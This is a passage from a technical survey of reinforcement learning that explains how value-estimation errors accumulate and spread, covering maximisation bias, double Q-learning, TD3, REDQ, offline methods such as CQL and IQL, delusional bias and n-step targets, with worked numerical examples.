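
and the loss again tends to at most 2ε/(1−γ)². Here ε is the whole value error of each evaluation, whereas in value iteration it is the fitting error of one round.

Scherrer and Lesner took their chain from a 1996 book by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, who had used it to show that the policy iteration bound is tight. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends the result to modified policy iteration, a family of methods between value iteration and policy iteration. The course notes *Approximate dynamic programming* (2023) prove that one factor of 1/(1−γ) disappears here too if the policies stop changing, which is not guaranteed in general.

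Scherrer and Lesner also found a remedy. In the chain, each round's policy makes its mistake in a different state. An agent that uses the latest policy for its first step, the one before it for the second step, and so on, pays to stay in state k+1 once and then moves on. If the agent loops over the last m policies of value iteration, the loss for state values is at most

2γε/((1−γ)(1−γ^m)).

At γ = 0.99, the bound is 19,800ε for m = 1, about 2,070ε for m = 10 and 312ε for m = 100. The method requires storing m policies, which takes a lot of memory if each is a large network.

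### Average errors and the weight of late rounds

Training a network by least squares keeps its average error small, but the bounds above require a small error everywhere. Munos instead bounds the loss in each state using the fitting errors at the states the agent could reach from it by following the optimal policy or the learner's sequence of greedy policies. In the resulting bound, √C times the root mean square error replaces the worst-case fitting error, where C is the concentrability coefficient for these paths.

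Munos gives an N-state chain with deterministic transitions in which C equals N if it is defined using single transitions, but doesn't depend on N if it is defined using the discounted future distribution of states.

*Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) tightens the bound further by replacing the largest ratio between the two distributions with the ratio's root mean square over the data. In a chain of 1,000 states where the policy drifts to one end and the data are uniform, the largest ratio approaches 1,000 and the root mean square is about 32. The loss bound contains the square root of this quantity, so the factor falls from about 32 to about 5.6. A rarely sampled state with a very high ratio therefore adds less to the loss than the older bounds suggested.

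Farahmand and colleagues' bound also weights each round's error separately. An error made j rounds before the end passes through j more discounted targets, so its weight shrinks as γ^j. At γ = 0.99, an error made 500 rounds before the end has 0.7% of the weight of an error in the final round. They suggest using more samples or a more powerful function approximator in later rounds.

How much a learner gains by giving later rounds more samples depends on the discount factor. Suppose it draws fresh samples in each of 500 rounds, and its fitting error in each round scales inversely with the square root of the number of samples. At γ = 0.99, the allocation that minimises the weighted sum of errors gives the last round 28 times as many samples as the first, but lowers the sum by only 22% compared with an equal split. At γ = 0.9, the best allocation lowers it by 75%. This calculation treats the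 data distribution as fixed. If the agent collects its own data, a poor early policy can leave important states unvisited, which may do lasting harm.

Policy iteration can also need less coverage if it changes the policy more cautiously. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares several versions. In the table, ε now stands for the average shortfall of a greedy decision over the training distribution, and constants are left out.

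| Method | States the data must cover | Loss bound grows as | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy iteration | Those that any sequence of policies could reach | ε/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) |
| Conservative policy iteration, which mixes a little of each new policy into the old one | Those that the best policy visits | ε/(1−γ)² | γ/ε² |
| Policy search by dynamic programming, which runs the stored policies in reverse order | Those that the best policy visits | ε log(1/ε)/(1−γ)² | log(1/ε)/(1−γ) |

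At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the formulas give about 460 rounds for the first and third methods and 9,900 for the second. The two methods with the weaker coverage requirement must store a policy for every round.

### Penalising large policy changes

Another way to limit policy changes also lets errors from different rounds cancel. In each state, the learner chooses the new policy that maximises the average of Q̂_k minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy. The solution is

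π_{k+1}(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) exp(Q̂_k(s,a)/λ).

If the first policy is uniform, repeating this step gives a policy proportional to exp((Q̂₀ + Q̂₁ + … + Q̂_k)/λ). The agent acts on the sum of all its estimates so far, whereas a greedy agent uses only the latest one.

The effect on the bound is large. If λ is constant, the policy update is exact and the targets include the penalty, then after k rounds

performance loss ≤ 2/(1−γ) × max |(e₁ + … + e_k)/k| + a term that shrinks as 1/k,

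where the maximum is over states and actions. The horizon appears once instead of twice, and the errors are averaged before their absolute value is taken, so positive and negative errors cancel.

In the corridor example with random errors of standard deviation 0.1, the difference between the latest estimates has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Averaging the estimates over 10,000 rounds reduces the standard deviation to 0.14, which makes a wrong choice practically impossible. The average has to cover many rounds because successive estimates share most of their accumulated error. Averaging over 100 rounds would reduce the standard deviation by only about 14%.

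Constant errors don't cancel. If the errors are −0.0051 and +0.0051 in every round, averaging over rounds leaves them unchanged, and the agent still ends up in the wrong corridor. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) also notes that errors cancel only under specific conditions and that those made early in training are typically large. It proposes a larger penalty in rounds with larger errors, which gives the estimates from those rounds less weight in the sum.

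Many methods also add a bonus for random action choice. The weight on older estimates then shrinks by a factor β, between 0 and 1, in each round, so the errors form a moving average. A higher β averages over more rounds but slows learning. *StaQ* (Davey, Shilova and colleagues, 2025) shows that the averaging also works for policy iteration. Its method stores the last M Q-functions and computes the policy directly from their weighted sum, which avoids the error from fitting an actor network. With β = 0.95 and M = 100, the estimates it drops would have had only 0.6% of the total weight.

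On MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, a larger M improved performance up to a threshold, beyond which the method did about as well as one that kept every Q-function. The method works only with a finite set of actions. Methods such as TRPO approximate the policy update by following gradients, and Davey and colleagues note that this adds a separate error that doesn't depend on the accuracy of the Q-function.

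### Learning on-policy with a limited function class

The fitting error can be small in every round only if the function class can represent the targets. With a more limited class, the result depends on where the training data come from. Suppose TD learning trains a Q̂ that is linear in a fixed set of features, for one fixed policy π. Suppose also that the training is on-policy, meaning that the state-action pairs come from the long-run distribution of π.

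TD learning then converges to the Q̂ that is the least-squares fit to its own targets. Let b be the root mean square error of the best fit to Q^π in the class, and x that of the TD solution. The TD solution's error is the sum of its difference from the best fit, which lies in the class, and the best fit's error, which is perpendicular to the class. The mean squares of these two parts therefore add up to x².

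The first part is at most γx. The targets for Q̂ and for Q^π differ by γ times the expected error at the next pair, and on-policy the next pair has the same distribution as the current one, so taking this expectation can't increase the root mean square. Fitting can't increase it either. Hence

x² ≤ γ²x² + b², or x ≤ b/√(1−γ²).

At γ = 0.99 the factor is 7.1, so if the best function in the class has an error of 0.1, the TD solution has an error of at most 0.71. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved in 1997 that on-policy TD learning with linear features converges, and bounded its error with the same argument about the next pair's distribution. Adding the two parts without using the right angle gives the weaker factor 1/(1−γ), which is 100. Both factors bound only the average error for a single fixed policy.

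### Off-policy updates can diverge

Without on-policy data, the estimates can grow without limit even when the function class contains the exact answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. The first state leads to the second, and their estimated values are w and 2w respectively. All rewards are zero, so w = 0 is exactly right.

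Suppose that the learner updates only the first state. Its target is γ × 2w, so with step size 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the update is

w ← w + 0.1 × (1.98w − w) = 1.098w.

The estimate grows by 9.8% per update, or about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. Every update raises the estimate of the first state towards its target but raises the target almost twice as much, because both depend on w. The value iteration bound doesn't rule out this growth, because its ε must also bound the error in states the learner doesn't train on. The fitting error in the second state is proportional to w, so no fixed ε limits it.

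On-policy training would correct the growth. Suppose the second state leads back to itself 90% of the time and otherwise ends the episode. Each update there multiplies w by 0.956, and an episode has on average ten such updates for each update of the first state. Together, these eleven updates shrink w by about 30%. If the learner instead updates both states equally often, w grows by 5% with each pair of updates.

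Sutton and Barto call the combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning the deadly triad. Murphy says the divergence arises because bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise a fixed objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that computing the targets with a frozen copy of w doesn't stop the divergence in the example. It only slows the growth, since w moves towards 1.98 times its frozen value and the copy is then updated to the new, larger w.

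### How often deep Q-networks diverge

DQN combines all three parts of the triad and still learned to play Atari games. To find out when it fails, van Hasselt and colleagues trained 336 variants of it three times on each of 57 games. They limited rewards to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in magnitude. They counted a run as softly diverging if any estimate exceeded this bound.

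No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61% of runs with plain Q-learning, which has no frozen copy, and in 94% of those with one-step targets. Longer multi-step targets made it rarer. Double Q-learning, which limits the upward bias from the maximum and here also used a frozen copy, showed soft divergence in about 10% of runs. Q-learning with a frozen copy, the rule DQN uses, was also among the most stable.

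Contrary to the researchers' expectations, larger networks raised the instability rate of plain Q-learning from 53% to 67%. Prioritised replay trains more often on transitions with large TD errors, which moves the data further from the policy's own distribution. It raised the rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

Estimates often rose above a million and then came back below 100. The estimates in the two-state example also grow and then converge to zero when the learner can adjust a second parameter, u, and the estimates are w(1+u) and w(2+u). Runs with unrealistic values usually played worse, but some plain Q-learning runs had estimates around 1,000 and still played reasonably well, probably because the actions shared the errors, which therefore didn't change their ranking.

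Later work has not removed the risk of divergence. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's success to experience replay and frozen copies of the network, which made training stable enough in practice. *Learning to Play* (2026) suggests on-policy learning to improve convergence, but cites a case in which on-policy training also diverged.

Estimates can also stay bounded while the policy gets worse. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Does DQN Learn?*, ran DQN on 100 random problems with 10 states and 10 actions. More than half of the runs ended with a worse policy than they started with, and in about a fifth the policy was significantly worse. Random problems have no regularities for a network to exploit, so this failure rate probably doesn't carry over to games or robots.

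Gopalan and Thoppe's second experiment isolates the cause. They replaced the network with a linear function that could represent Q* exactly and kept DQN's replay, frozen copy and occasional random actions. Of three runs from the same starting point near the optimal policy, one found the optimal policy, one settled on a worse policy and one kept switching between two worse policies. The greedy policy determines which data the learner sees, so each greedy policy pulls the weights towards a different point. If that point lies in a region where another policy is greedy, the pull changes direction once the weights enter that region, and the weights can get stuck at the border. Gopalan and Thoppe prove that patterns of this kind govern the long-run behaviour of the linear version, and more data or computation would not prevent them.

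### Watching the errors during training

The easiest check is to log the largest absolute estimate throughout training and compare it with the largest possible absolute value, which is the largest absolute reward divided by 1−γ. Any estimate above this limit is wrong. Checking only at the end of training can miss estimates that exceeded the limit earlier and then fell back below it.

Just before each update of the frozen copy, a tester can also compute the average signed difference between Q̂ and its targets on held-out transitions, separately for each group of similar states and actions. If a group's average keeps the same sign over many rounds, its fitting errors will accumulate, and the remedy is a richer function class or more data for that group. If the sign varies, averaging over rounds should help.

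This test can miss small errors that matter. If the sampled targets have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a constant error of 0.0051 at two standard errors takes about 150,000 transitions per corridor. When two long-run options are close in value, simulating both and comparing their returns with the estimates is easier.

### A good approximation can be hard to find

The bounds describe how errors spread once the fitting errors are known. Even if a function class contains a good approximation of Q*, finding it may take too many samples.

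Lattimore and colleagues use a needle-in-a-haystack argument for single decisions. Suppose that one of a million actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. With about 11,000 suitable features, some linear function matches all million rewards to within 0.1, whichever action has the reward. The features therefore don't help the learner find that action, which takes about half a million tries on average. In 2020, Simon Du and colleagues proved a similar result for sequences of decisions, in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

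Lattimore and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because it is judged by its average error on the kind of data it was trained on. A learner that picks the action with the highest estimate needs to be accurate at whichever action it picks.

A less ambitious goal takes far fewer samples. Suppose that d features can fit the Q-function of every policy to within ε, and that a simulator can restart from any state and action. Lattimore and colleagues show that approximate policy iteration then reaches a loss of order ε√d/(1−γ)² with about d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴) samples. Ignoring constants, the loss bound is 1,000 when d = 100, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. That is ten times the largest possible value when rewards are at most 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at these settings, though it does show how the requirements grow.

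Extra structure can remove the dependence on d from the loss. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (Du, Yang and Wang, 2024) assumes an undiscounted task of H steps in which, at each step, a linear function of only k of the d features is within ε of Q*. The obvious method learns backwards from the last step, but its error can double at each step, because estimating every action's value to better than 2ε requires trying nearly all the actions. Over 20 steps, the error could grow by a factor of about a million. The paper's algorithm instead discards, at each step, candidate functions whose Bellman error is too large. Its loss is at most 2Hε (40ε over 20 steps) plus sampling error. The number of samples grows as d^k, so the method is practical only when very few features matter.

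They also prove that no algorithm can do much better with a reasonable number of samples. Their hard example divides the task into blocks of T two-way choices, and only one of the 2^T paths through each block ends in a reward, of size ε. The same function approximates Q* well no matter which paths are rewarded, so having it doesn't help the learner find them. With T = 20, each block has about a million paths, and a learner with far fewer samples than that will probably miss the rewards and lose about Hε/20. Halving this loss by sampling would require searching blocks of 40 choices, with about a trillion paths each, whereas a function class with half the approximation error halves it directly.

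## Preventing overestimated actions from entering the targets

The bounds in the previous section allow fitting errors of either sign. The maximum in the Q-learning target tends to select estimates that are too high over those that are too low, so errors that average zero before the maximum average more than zero after it. This effect is called maximisation bias.

### Why the maximum is too high

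Suppose two actions are both worth 10 and the learner estimates them at 11 and 9. The errors average zero, but the higher estimate is 1 too high, whichever action it belongs to. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves more generally that if m actions are equally good and the errors in their estimates add up to zero, with a root mean square of e, the highest estimate is at least e/√(m−1) too high. The proof doesn't depend on the source of the errors, so random rewards, scarce data and a network that is too small can all cause overestimation.

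Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the average size of the bias for random errors. Let m actions have the same true value, and let each estimate have an independent error spread uniformly between −ε and +ε. Write each error as −ε + 2εu, where u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest u is below y only if all m of them are, which has probability y^m. Its mean is the area under 1 − y^m from 0 to 1, which is m/(m+1). The highest estimate is therefore too high by an average of

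−ε + 2ε × m/(m+1) = ε(m−1)/(m+1).

Atari games have up to 18 actions. With ε = 1, the average overestimate is 17/19 = 0.895 per maximum. If every state is like this and each round of training adds fresh noise, the bias b of the estimates settles where

b = γ(b + 0.895),

which gives b ≈ 89 at γ = 0.99. If rewards are at most 1, that is almost as large as the highest possible value, 100.

This is a worst case, because the bias depends on the action gaps. If the best action's value exceeds every other action's by more than 2ε, its estimate is always the highest and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expect a bias near the maximum in navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small bias in board games, where few moves are good. Having more actions increases the bias. For normal errors with standard deviation σ, *QSIM* (2026) bounds the bias by σ√(2 ln M), where M is the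 number of actions. Five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions, so the bound is 4.8σ.

### Uniform and uneven overestimation

An overestimate that is the same for every action doesn't change their ranking, as the corridor example showed. But even when every maximum adds the same bias, the total bias is larger in states with more maxima ahead of them.

Thrun and Schwartz illustrate this with tasks in which the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The final step has a value of 1. If every maximum adds c, the step before it gets an estimate of γ(1+c), which is above 1 if c is larger than 1/γ − 1. The estimates then increase with distance from the goal. With γ = 0.99 and five actions, errors of ε = 0.016 are enough to cause this. With ε = 0.05, the estimates rise from 1 at the goal towards 3.3 far from it, so the greedy policy avoids the goal.

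In experiments with a simulated robot, learning worked at lower discount factors but failed completely at γ = 0.98. The values from one type of network often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated the value of its policy on all 49 Atari games they tested. On Pong the overestimate was slight and play was still optimal. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor the scores fell as the estimates began to grow enormously. Learning was much more stable when they changed only how the target used the maximum, so the maximum was probably the cause.

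Underestimates spread less easily, because an undervalued action doesn't affect the maximum when another action has a higher estimate. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates, and the bound for underestimates is sharper. This is indirect evidence, since a difference between upper bounds need not appear in every training run.

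### Choosing with one estimate and evaluating with another

Maximisation bias arises because the same errors decide which action looks best and how good it looks. Double Q-learning, which van Hasselt introduced in *Double Q-learning* (2010), separates the two steps. The learner keeps two functions, Q̂₁ and Q̂₂, and updates one of them at random after each transition. When it updates Q̂₁, it finds the action with the highest Q̂₁ in the next state and uses the value that Q̂₂ gives to that action:

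y = r + γQ̂₂(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest Q̂₁(s′,a).

If the errors of the two functions are independent, Q̂₂ does not tend to overestimate the action that Q̂₁ chooses. However, Q̂₁ sometimes chooses a worse action, and the target is then too low on average. Suppose that two actions are worth 1 and 0 and that every estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1. Q̂₁ chooses the worse action 24% of the time, so Q̂₂'s estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76. The maximum of one function's estimates averages 1.20. The correct value is 1, so in this example Double Q-learning replaces an overestimate of 0.20 with an underestimate of 0.24.

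Double DQN, the version that van Hasselt and colleagues built for neural networks, needs no second learned function. The current network chooses the action and DQN's frozen copy evaluates it. This adds almost no computation, and with settings tuned for DQN it raised the median score on 49 games from 93.5% to 114.7% of human performance. Some games got worse, such as Centipede, which fell from 63% to 21%. Choosing and evaluating are not fully separated, because the frozen copy is an older version of the same network. Immediately after each refresh the two are identical, and the rule is ordinary Q-learning. The tuned version of Double DQN therefore refreshes the copy a third as often.

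*Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) trains two Q-functions, as in the original double Q-learning, and uses each to evaluate actions in the other's targets. The two functions share all hidden layers and train on different batches. Across 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, the method beat Double DQN on 47 games and raised the aggregate score by 31%. Double DQN still overestimated on every game except Montezuma's Revenge, and the new method reduced the overestimation on 42 games. Training took 11% longer.

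Separating the functions more fully reduced overestimation but sometimes made play worse. With two entirely separate networks, the values were often too low, training took 25% longer than with Double DQN, and the score improved on Double DQN's by 23%. Giving each network its own memory of past transitions lowered the estimates further and substantially hurt performance. The researchers suggest that each function then has to generalise from less data.

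### The minimum of two critics

An actor-critic method with continuous actions has no explicit maximum, but the actor climbs the critic's estimates and so favours actions that the critic overvalues. Fujimoto and colleagues tried Double DQN's rule here and found that it helped little, because the actor changes so slowly that the current and frozen critics remain nearly the same. TD3 instead trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

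y = r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′,a′), Q̂₂(s′,a′)),

where a′ is the actor's action with the smoothing noise described earlier. The table gives the average scores over ten runs for TD3 and for versions that replace only this part.

| Target | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two critics (TD3) | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| One critic | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
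| Double Q-learning with two actors | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN's rule | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Taking the minimum made a fivefold difference on the ant but no worthwhile difference on the half-cheetah. *ADDQ* (2025), which adapts the amount of double estimation to the local overestimation, also found that on robot tasks neither its method nor plain double estimation performed nearly as well as taking the minimum.

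Taking the minimum of two critics causes underestimation. If the actor's action is fixed and the critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate averages 0.56σ below the true value. With fresh errors in every round of bootstrapping, this bias grows to about 56σ at γ = 0.99. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* considers underestimation less harmful than overestimation, because underestimation may slow improvement while overestimation drives the actor towards actions whose estimated values are falsely high.

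The underestimation is also larger where the critics disagree more, because the minimum of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. Fujimoto and colleagues regard the resulting preference for states with reliable estimates as a benefit, but it can also keep an agent away from good states that it has seldom visited. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for disagreement to the critics' loss. A strong penalty could make the critics identical, and taking the minimum would then no longer reduce overestimation.

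### Larger ensembles

Averaging K critics with independent errors divides the noise, and so the maximisation bias, by √K. The average never overcorrects, but some overestimation remains for any finite K. Taking the minimum of all K critics can instead cause underestimation, because each added critic lowers the target further.

Randomized ensembled double Q-learning (REDQ), by Chen, Wang and colleagues, combines the two. It trains N critics and computes each target from the minimum over a random M of them. The researchers prove that the average bias depends on M but not on N, while a larger N reduces the variance of the ensemble's average. For two equally good actions and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the larger of the two actions' minima has an average error of +0.56σ for M = 1, −0.10σ for M = 2 and −0.43σ for M = 3.

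With N = 10, M = 2 and 20 updates per step in the environment, REDQ learned much faster on four simulated robots than soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that takes the minimum of two critics. Halfway through training, it scored 1.4 times as much as a method that learns a model of the environment, and at the end it scored 1.1 times as much. But REDQ makes 200 critic updates per step, compared with two for standard SAC. *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the method computationally intensive and looks for ways to use a smaller ensemble.

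Later experiments suggest the minimum may not always be needed. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 tasks, with ten runs each. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard range, reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. In agents that already used general techniques such as layer normalisation, adding the minimum often lowered performance. The best choice varied by task, and layer normalisation was essential for a simulated dog but did very poorly on a set of robot-arm tasks.

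In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained humanoid robots without layer normalisation and found that the minimum of the two critics generally worked better than their average. They recommend choosing between the two for each task. These results suggest keeping the minimum in an unnormalised network and comparing it with the average in a normalised one.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

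An agent that collects its own data corrects an overestimated action value by trying the action. An offline agent can't do this. The maximum in the target is taken over every action, including those missing from the dataset, whose values the network can only extrapolate.

Suppose that every action in some state gives zero reward and leads back to the same state, so all true values are zero. The data contain only one of the actions. If the network's estimate for some missing action is always 2% above its estimate for the recorded one, each round multiplies the recorded action's estimate by 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.0098. An initial estimate of 0.01 grows to about 170 in 1,000 rounds, and more data on the recorded action would not prevent this.

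Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ; Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) builds its targets by best-of-N selection, taking the maximum Q-value only over slightly adjusted actions sampled from a model that imitates the data. This excludes the least reliable estimates, but taking the maximum still favours overestimates, so BCQ also uses two critics and gives more weight to the lower estimate. Its values can still be unreliable because the imitation model may propose actions that are missing from the data.

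Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, allows every action but penalises high estimates. It adds to the usual loss

α × (average Q̂ over the policy's actions − average Q̂ over the recorded actions).

With a separate table entry for each pair and a loss of half the squared TD error, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q̂(s,a) = y(s,a) − α(π(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1),

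where β(a|s) is the action's share of the data in that state. Let α = 1, and let the policy choose two actions equally often while the data contain them 10% and 90% of the time. The rare action's estimate is then 4 below its target and the common one's is 0.44 above. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is 1.78 too low.

CQL's values are thus deliberately inaccurate, so they can support a cautious choice of action but don't predict returns. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, describes CQL as one of the best-performing offline methods but warns that its penalty can cause large deviations in the value estimates. In a table, the estimate for an action that never appears in the data would fall without limit, because no target counteracts the penalty.

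IQL (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids using unrecorded actions in its targets. It learns a state value V̂(s) from the Q̂-values of recorded actions and uses r + γV̂(s′) as the target. When fitting V̂, it weights squared errors by τ where Q̂ is above V̂ and by 1−τ where it is below. With τ = 0.5, V̂ is the average Q̂-value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V̂ approaches their maximum Q̂-value.

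For example, let half the recorded actions in a state be worth 10 and half 0. With τ = 0.9, V̂ satisfies 0.9 × (10 − V̂) = 0.1 × V̂, which gives 9. If only a tenth of the actions are worth 10, V̂ is 5. IQL therefore undervalues states where good actions are rare in the data. Raising τ reduces this error but makes V̂ more sensitive to overestimates among the recorded actions.

*B3C* (2025), a method for offline learning with several agents, caps the next-state value in the target at the return of the best episode in the dataset. This keeps the targets from growing without limit and needs no extra model. But if the best episode returned 100, the cap doesn't change an estimate of 90 for a state worth 20. The cap can also be too low for a policy that combines the best parts of several episodes.

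Theory supports pessimism when the data cover only some state-action pairs. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) analyses Q-learning with a KL penalty. The basic method's error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Making the targets pessimistic by subtracting a bonus removes this factor. This compares guarantees rather than measured errors, and according to the paper, extra structure in the problem can also remove the factor without pessimism.

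### Targets that no policy can achieve

Errors can also enter the targets without noise. A function class with limited capacity can express only some greedy policies, but each target takes the maximum over actions in one state, independently of the other states. A target may then assume a combination of actions that no greedy policy in the class can produce. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018), in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, call this delusional bias.

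Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action 2 moves one state forward, and in state 4 it ends the episode with a reward of 2. Action 1 ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and leads to state 4 with probability 0.1. The Q-function has two weights:

| State | Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ | 0.8w₁ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8w₁ |
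| 3 | 0 | −w₁ |
| 4 | w₂ | −w₁ |

Taking action 2 everywhere would earn 2, but no greedy policy in the class can do this, because choosing action 2 requires a positive w₁ in state 2 and a negative w₁ in state 3. The best greedy policy uses the weights −2 and 0.5. It takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, which earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

Q-learning, with half of its actions random, doesn't find this policy. When w₁ is negative, action 2 looks good in state 3, so the target for moving there from state 2 is high. Fitting that target raises w₁, which lowers the estimated value of action 2 in states 3 and 4. The weights settle at about −0.235 and 0.279. In state 4, action 1 then looks better than action 2 (0.279 against 0.235), and the policy earns only 0.3.

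Neither more data nor a second estimator removes this bias, because the example contains no estimation noise. A larger network can express more policies, but any fixed architecture still rules some out. Lu and colleagues also give examples where delusional bias causes divergence, and one where training with γ = 0 gives a better policy than training with γ = 1, even when policies are scored by undiscounted return.

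Their remedy stores several values for each state-action pair, each with the set of weights that would justify it, and discards combinations that no weights can produce. They prove that it finds the best policy in the class. Its running time is polynomial for linear functions but grows too fast for large networks, for which they suggest only approximate versions.

### Signs of trouble

The most direct check is the signed bias described earlier, which Nagarajan and colleagues measure on the nearly greedy policy's own episodes. It is positive when predicted values exceed achieved returns on average. The returns must use the same reward limits as training. If the time limit cuts an episode short, the tester has to add an estimate of the missing return. At γ = 0.99, this estimate matters only for the last few hundred steps.

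In offline learning there may be no returns from the new policy. The tester can instead compare Q̂ for the policy's actions with Q̂ for the recorded actions in the same states. If the difference keeps widening during training, the policy is probably moving towards actions whose values the tester can't check against the data.

| Sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates exceed the highest achievable return | Overestimation feeding back through the targets | Double Q-learning, or the minimum of two critics |
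| Scores fall while estimates rise | Uneven overestimation | The same, or layer normalisation |
| Estimates stay well below achieved returns and learning is slow | Too much pessimism | The average of the critics, or a smaller M |
| The two critics drift apart | Underestimation that differs between states | More critics, or a penalty for disagreement |
| Offline, the policy's actions look far better than the recorded ones | Guesses about missing actions | IQL, or a larger α in CQL |
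| After each fit, the greedy actions contradict those assumed in the targets, always in the same states | Delusional bias | A richer function class |

The last sign can be misleading because policy churn also changes greedy actions. A conflict that recurs in the same states after many fits is better evidence than a single change.

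## Reducing the number of bootstrapping steps

The remedies in the previous section make each bootstrapped target more accurate. A learner can also bootstrap fewer times between a state and the goal. With one-step targets, the value of a state 2,000 steps from the goal depends on a chain of 2,000 estimates, and an error in any of them carries back to that state's value.

### Targets that use several rewards

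An n-step target adds up n observed rewards before it uses an estimate:

y = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n−1} + γ^n max over a′ of Q̂(s_{t+n},a′).

An error in Q̂ is now multiplied by γ^n instead of γ. If the logged actions are as good as the best ones, the earlier derivation still applies, and a fitting error of at most ε per round leads to a value error of at most ε/(1−γ^n).

| n | Error factor at γ = 0.99 | Error factor at γ = 0.999 |
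|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 200 |
| 25 | 4.5 | 40 |
| 64 | 2.1 | 16 |

In the two-corridor example, errors of opposite sign reversed the choice once they exceeded 0.005 per round. This threshold rises to about 0.024 with n = 5 and about 0.24 with n = 64.

This gain assumes that long targets are as easy to fit as short ones. Jawaid (2026), in *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking*, states the assumption that each backup (one use of a bootstrapped target) adds at most the same error, and warns that it may fail with deep networks. Longer targets can still give a better bound if they are somewhat harder to fit. At γ = 0.99, five-step targets give a better bound than one-step targets as long as their fitting error is less than 4.9 times as large, and for 64-step targets the limit is 47 times.

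Reward noise can account for all of the extra error that longer targets allow per round. The sum of 64 discounted rewards with independent noise has six times the standard deviation of a single reward. If fresh reward noise in each round were the only error, the final estimate would have the same standard deviation for every n, 7.1 times that of a single reward. Longer targets instead help against errors made by the network and the optimiser.

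The gain also depends on whether the errors keep the same sign. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) puts the improvement at up to n-fold, which is right for constant errors. Its theorem, however, covers zero-mean noise, for which the squared error falls by a factor of up to n and the error itself by a factor of only about √n.

### The combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans et al., 2025) tested the effect on a task called combination-lock, which has between 256 and 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches the end, with no discounting. A state's encoding gives no information about its position, so the learner has to memorise the correct action for every state. A greedy policy that chooses the wrong action in even one state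 along the way never reaches the end.

The researchers trained one-step and 64-step versions of DQN for 5 million updates, each on data that suited it. As the lock grew longer, the one-step learner's success rate fell faster than the 64-step learner's. The two learners had similar TD errors, which supports the equal-error assumption for this task, but the one-step learner had much larger value errors. Those errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, as expected if they accumulate along the chain. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower updates of the frozen copy helped the one-step learner little or not at all, whereas the 64-step learner did much better with the default network.

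The errors are largest at the start of the lock, where they do the most harm because the action gap is smallest. A wrong action in the first state wastes only one step, so the gap there is 1, and it grows by 1 with each state along the lock.

The data probably inflate the 64-step learner's success rate, because half of its segments contain 64 correct actions and the other half 64 wrong ones. The target for a wrong action therefore includes the penalty for 63 more wrong actions, which widens the gap between correct and wrong actions in the first state from 1 to 64. Targets for correct actions remain exact, so this is less likely to explain the difference in value error.

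### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then used four simulated robot tasks from OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from fixed data. A humanoid had to cross a giant maze, and a robot arm had to solve two button puzzles and rearrange eight cubes. Scripted policies generated up to a billion transitions per task, a thousand times the usual amount. The learners received exact states instead of images, and the researchers removed goals that were unlike the data.

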